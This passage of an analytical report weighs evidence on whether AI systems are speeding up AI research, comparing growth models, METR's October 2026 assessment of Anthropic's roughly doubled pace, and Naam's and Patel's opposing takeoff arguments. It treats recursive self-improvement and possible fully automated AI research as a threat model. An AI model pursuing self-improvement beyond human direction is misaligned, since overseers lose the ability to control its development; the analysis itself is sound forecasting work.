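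Tadepalli says greater capability alone can't sustain the loop, because a fixed number of AI workers would be spread over more and more tasks. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model it can, because a more capable AI system speeds up research even if it is no cheaper to run. Part of this disagreement is only about definitions, since Tadepalli counts better work on an automated task as efficiency rather than capability. The rest is about tasks that an AI system can't do yet. With a constant γ, enough copies can make up for any lack of ability, but in Tadepalli's model no number of copies can.

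The calibrations are closer than they look. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort and gets 1.07, while Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 from a similar calculation. But Cunningham and colleagues then allow for how little AI may contribute to research effort at present, whereas Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, when AI does nearly all the research. Both calculations could be right if the loop is too weak to sustain itself today but becomes strong enough later. Tadepalli's estimate is also more optimistic because his model leaves out experiment compute.

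None of the three papers models what happens when AI becomes much better than people at research. Tadepalli says his model doesn't suit fully automated research and leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Once AI can do every task that people can, his measure of capability is at its maximum, and any further improvement counts as efficiency. A superintelligence that chose far better experiments would look the same in his model as a larger staff of ordinary AI researchers, even if no staff of any size could have thought of those experiments.

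## Has AI's own work begun to speed up AI progress?

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them, and one company, Anthropic, seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did until late 2025. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, even when the developer adds no chips or people. Neither fact shows that this has started. A laboratory could hand half its work to AI systems that are no faster than its staff, and progress would continue at the old pace. If AI made research twice as fast and then gave no further speedup, progress would settle at the faster pace.

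### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does at different levels of autonomy. By Anthropic's count, the share that Claude "leads", meaning it carries out the work under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Naam notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks on the company's chart but completes none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the published share is wrong if Claude misjudges its own contribution.

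Even if the share is accurate, we can infer little from it about speed. Suppose the 26% refers to staff time and Claude's part of the work takes no time at all. By Amdahl's law, the other 74% would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. For a larger speed-up, the work that people still lead with Claude's help would also have to get faster.

OpenAI sorts its internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them and records how often its models succeed with and without human intervention. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. At that rate, they would complete 16 such tasks in a row 9% of the time if nobody corrected their mistakes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

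Naam compares these results with METR's time horizon. For an 80% success rate, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at three hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the horizon doubles with every five points on its capabilities index (ECI). That would give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about four hours and GPT-6 Astra about 11. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the equivalent horizon was about 15 minutes, and results in July were no better than the average for the first seven months of 2026. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, so the size of the gap means little. The lack of improvement is harder to dismiss, although researchers may have given newer models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some progress.

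In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can carry a research project from start to finish. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. The study covered only two questions, and both companies have since built stronger models. Still, it shows how an AI system could do nearly all the hours of work in a project without producing a finding that experts accept.

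### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In July, METR (2026) used the figure to estimate how much more productive researchers might be. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a standard formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, the gain is 2.3 to 2.7 times. Both estimates would be too high if AI writes longer programs for the same job, and too low if it also helps with reading, planning or analysis.

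Self-reported gains are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

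Asking people how much faster they work can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) pointed out that AI leads people to take on tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Someone who makes ten charts in the time that one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the extra nine may add almost nothing to the research. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, objecting to the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

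Controlled trials should give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI probably sped developers up, but called its new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

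### What the public trends show

If AI's help matters, models should eventually improve faster. On the ECI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and a difference of two points a year could easily be noise.

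A clearer change came in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. So progress can speed up because people discover a new way to train models, even if AI systems contribute little to the discovery.

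The time horizon shows a similar earlier change. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon at 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The time horizon can't show whether the pace changed again in 2026, because METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours and the best models had reached that level by the spring. At about that time, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

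### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then examined non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 key employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's training efficiency, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on running agents.

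The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which Todd thinks includes a larger set of internal benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero, but it would be too high if points take less work to gain higher on the scale.

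Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimated speedup surprised many people, including METR's own team, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input grew very fast.

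METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, it guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". If the share is 80%, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, which fits the arithmetic about the 26%.

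Both the 1.9 and the 80% could be too high or too low. METR's list of limitations, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and cases where AECI has understated gains in real-world usefulness. But AECI also favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the doubling reflects Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which could happen without any acceleration at the frontier.

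### What outsiders can check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The 80% figure is the hardest to assess because readers can't follow how METR derived it from the evidence. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

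Another difficulty is that the strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it included newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. Thezvi thinks that the released models alone could still support the argument that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

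Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

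Anthropic's earlier public account was more cautious than its private one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that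 they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September, before METR finished its work at Anthropic. (Cunningham himself works at METR.) The strength of their loop is the product of three numbers:

- The returns to research are about 1.
- Multiplying training efficiency by *e*, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the ECI (4.5 points per doubling).
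- One extra ECI point raises research productivity by some fraction *x*.

The loop sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × *x* is above 1. That requires an *x* above 0.154, which is their threshold of about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual value of *x*, Cunningham and colleagues use reports that AI has made engineers about four times as productive. The models gained 16 points over the relevant period. Dividing the natural logarithm of four, 1.39, by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9% per point. This gives the loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half the required strength.

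The result depends heavily on the fourfold figure. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed and varies the gain in research productivity over those 16 points.

| Gain in research productivity | Per ECI point | Loop strength | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3% | 0.19 | The fourfold gain, with staff as a third of research inputs |
| 2.8 times | 6% | 0.42 | METR's conversion of eight times as much code |
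| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | Reported gains for engineers |
| 12 times | 16% | 1.01 | The latest poll of Anthropic staff |

The first row matters because engineers aren't the only input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If a fourfold gain applies only to that third, it multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The last row is too generous, because the staff in that poll were using a newer model that probably scores more than 16 points above the starting model, which would spread the 12-fold gain over more points.

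But the average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Staff reported that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. If they were right and the new model is less than 4.5 points better, the loop would be above the threshold for that step. The polls are too weak to show that this happened, but they illustrate why Cunningham and colleagues, who think the return has been rising, don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

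The returns to research are also uncertain. Suppose research effort triples every year. If efficiency also triples, the returns are 1. If it grows tenfold, as Ho estimates for all training combined, the returns are about 2.1. The required gain per point then falls from 15% to 7%, and the loop, at 9%, is already above the threshold. But by the conversion above, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency should add about 15 ECI points a year. That equals the entire trend and leaves no contribution from the growth in training compute, so the tenfold estimate doesn't fit well with the rest of the calibration.

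### What a doubled pace implies

METR's measurement offers another way to estimate the strength of the loop. Suppose that people and a growing stock of chips alone would add 10 points a year, and that each point of progress improves research enough to add another half point. The 10 points then bring 5 more, which bring 2.5, and so on, until progress settles at 20 points a year. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, any loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*) if outside inputs keep growing steadily.

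So a loop at half the threshold doubles the pace of progress. A pace 1.9 times as fast implies a loop strength of 0.47, or 0.38 if AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration. These figures are close to the middle rows of the table, even though they come from benchmark scores instead of reports about productivity. If the loop is that strong, Anthropic's models would keep improving at about twice the old pace but wouldn't accelerate further unless the loop became stronger.

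The calculation could underestimate the loop's strength, because it assumes that AI did not help before October 2025 and that its help since then has already had its full effect. The estimate would be too high if Anthropic was mostly catching up, or if the index overstates recent gains.

### Naam's case against a takeoff

Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI. He describes a range from AI that makes human researchers more productive, through increasingly autonomous systems that still face diminishing returns, to a runaway loop that needs *accelerating* returns. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

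Naam's first reason, as Noahpinion summarises it, is that AI completes only short pieces of research on OpenAI's research tasks. He also thinks that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, so faster progress will need exponentially more money and compute. Garicano and Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive. Finally, Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the public record when he wrote in September.

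In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, Naam's estimate means a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with their 0.56. The first row of the table shows how the same fourfold gain could lead to both conclusions. The loop needs to be less than twice as strong if more productive engineers make all research more productive, but about five times as strong if compute for experiments holds the rest of the work back.

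METR's report casts doubt on the lower estimate, a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11% to 25% faster in the long run. That fits the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI causes most of the difference, but not its central estimate. METR also found that training compute didn't grow faster than before, which counts against the idea that only a surge in compute could produce such an acceleration.

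### Patel's reply from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the loop's past strength is a poor guide to its future strength because AI can go from useless to superhuman in a field within a few years. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI improves this quickly wherever developers can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice, as in programming contests.

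Patel then argues that AI research has the same properties. Much of it involves persistently trying many fairly simple ideas and connecting results from neighbouring fields, which current models do unusually well. Once AI matched the best researchers, automated engineers could also build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments for training their successors as developers have now.

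Naam partly agrees. He expects superhuman AI in "highly verifiable" fields, including formal mathematics and parts of programming. But improvements to AI are harder to verify than proofs, because one that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Models can practise small experiments thousands of times, but nobody can afford thousands of full-size training runs. Patel's comparison is therefore strongest for work such as making programs run faster, and weakest for designing new architectures and choosing research questions. The rejected papers suggest that agents were still weak at these last two tasks in mid-2026.

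The progress in mathematics also happened while people ran the research and compute kept growing. It shows how fast AI can acquire an ability, but not that the ability then speeds up the next round of AI research. Patel in effect predicts that the gain in research productivity per ECI point will jump from below 15% to well above it. An average over past models can't refute that prediction, but a record of sudden gains in other fields doesn't establish when the jump will happen or whether experiments will limit the benefit.

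### What each side would have to explain

The public frontier still advances at about 14 to 16 ECI points a year, while Anthropic's pace has doubled. Anyone who thinks the loop is about to sustain itself has to explain this difference. One possible explanation is that the companies have not released their strongest models. If so, the public index should rise unusually fast once models as good as Anthropic's internal ones come out. If it doesn't, Anthropic was probably either catching up or using an index that gives too much weight to tasks with checkable answers. In the second case, the acceleration might be only a narrow one in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

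A supporter also needs to explain what happens to the work AI can't yet do. Thezvi cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. But the tasks AI took over between February and August were presumably the easier ones. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

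Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, whereas a sceptic would expect diminishing returns to have slowed it down. Better training data or a new training method could be responsible, as reasoning models were in 2024, but METR looked at the internal evidence and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. A sceptic can reasonably refuse to take the 80% figure on trust, but would find it harder to explain away the entire doubling unless the index itself is misleading.

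More measurements like these could show which view is right. If outside inputs keep growing as they have and the loop stays at about half the threshold, Anthropic's pace should level off at around twice the old rate. If the pace goes on to triple and then quintuple while staff and chips grow no faster than before, the loop must be getting stronger. METR already reports signs that some growth rates have risen again, but the public can't see which ones.
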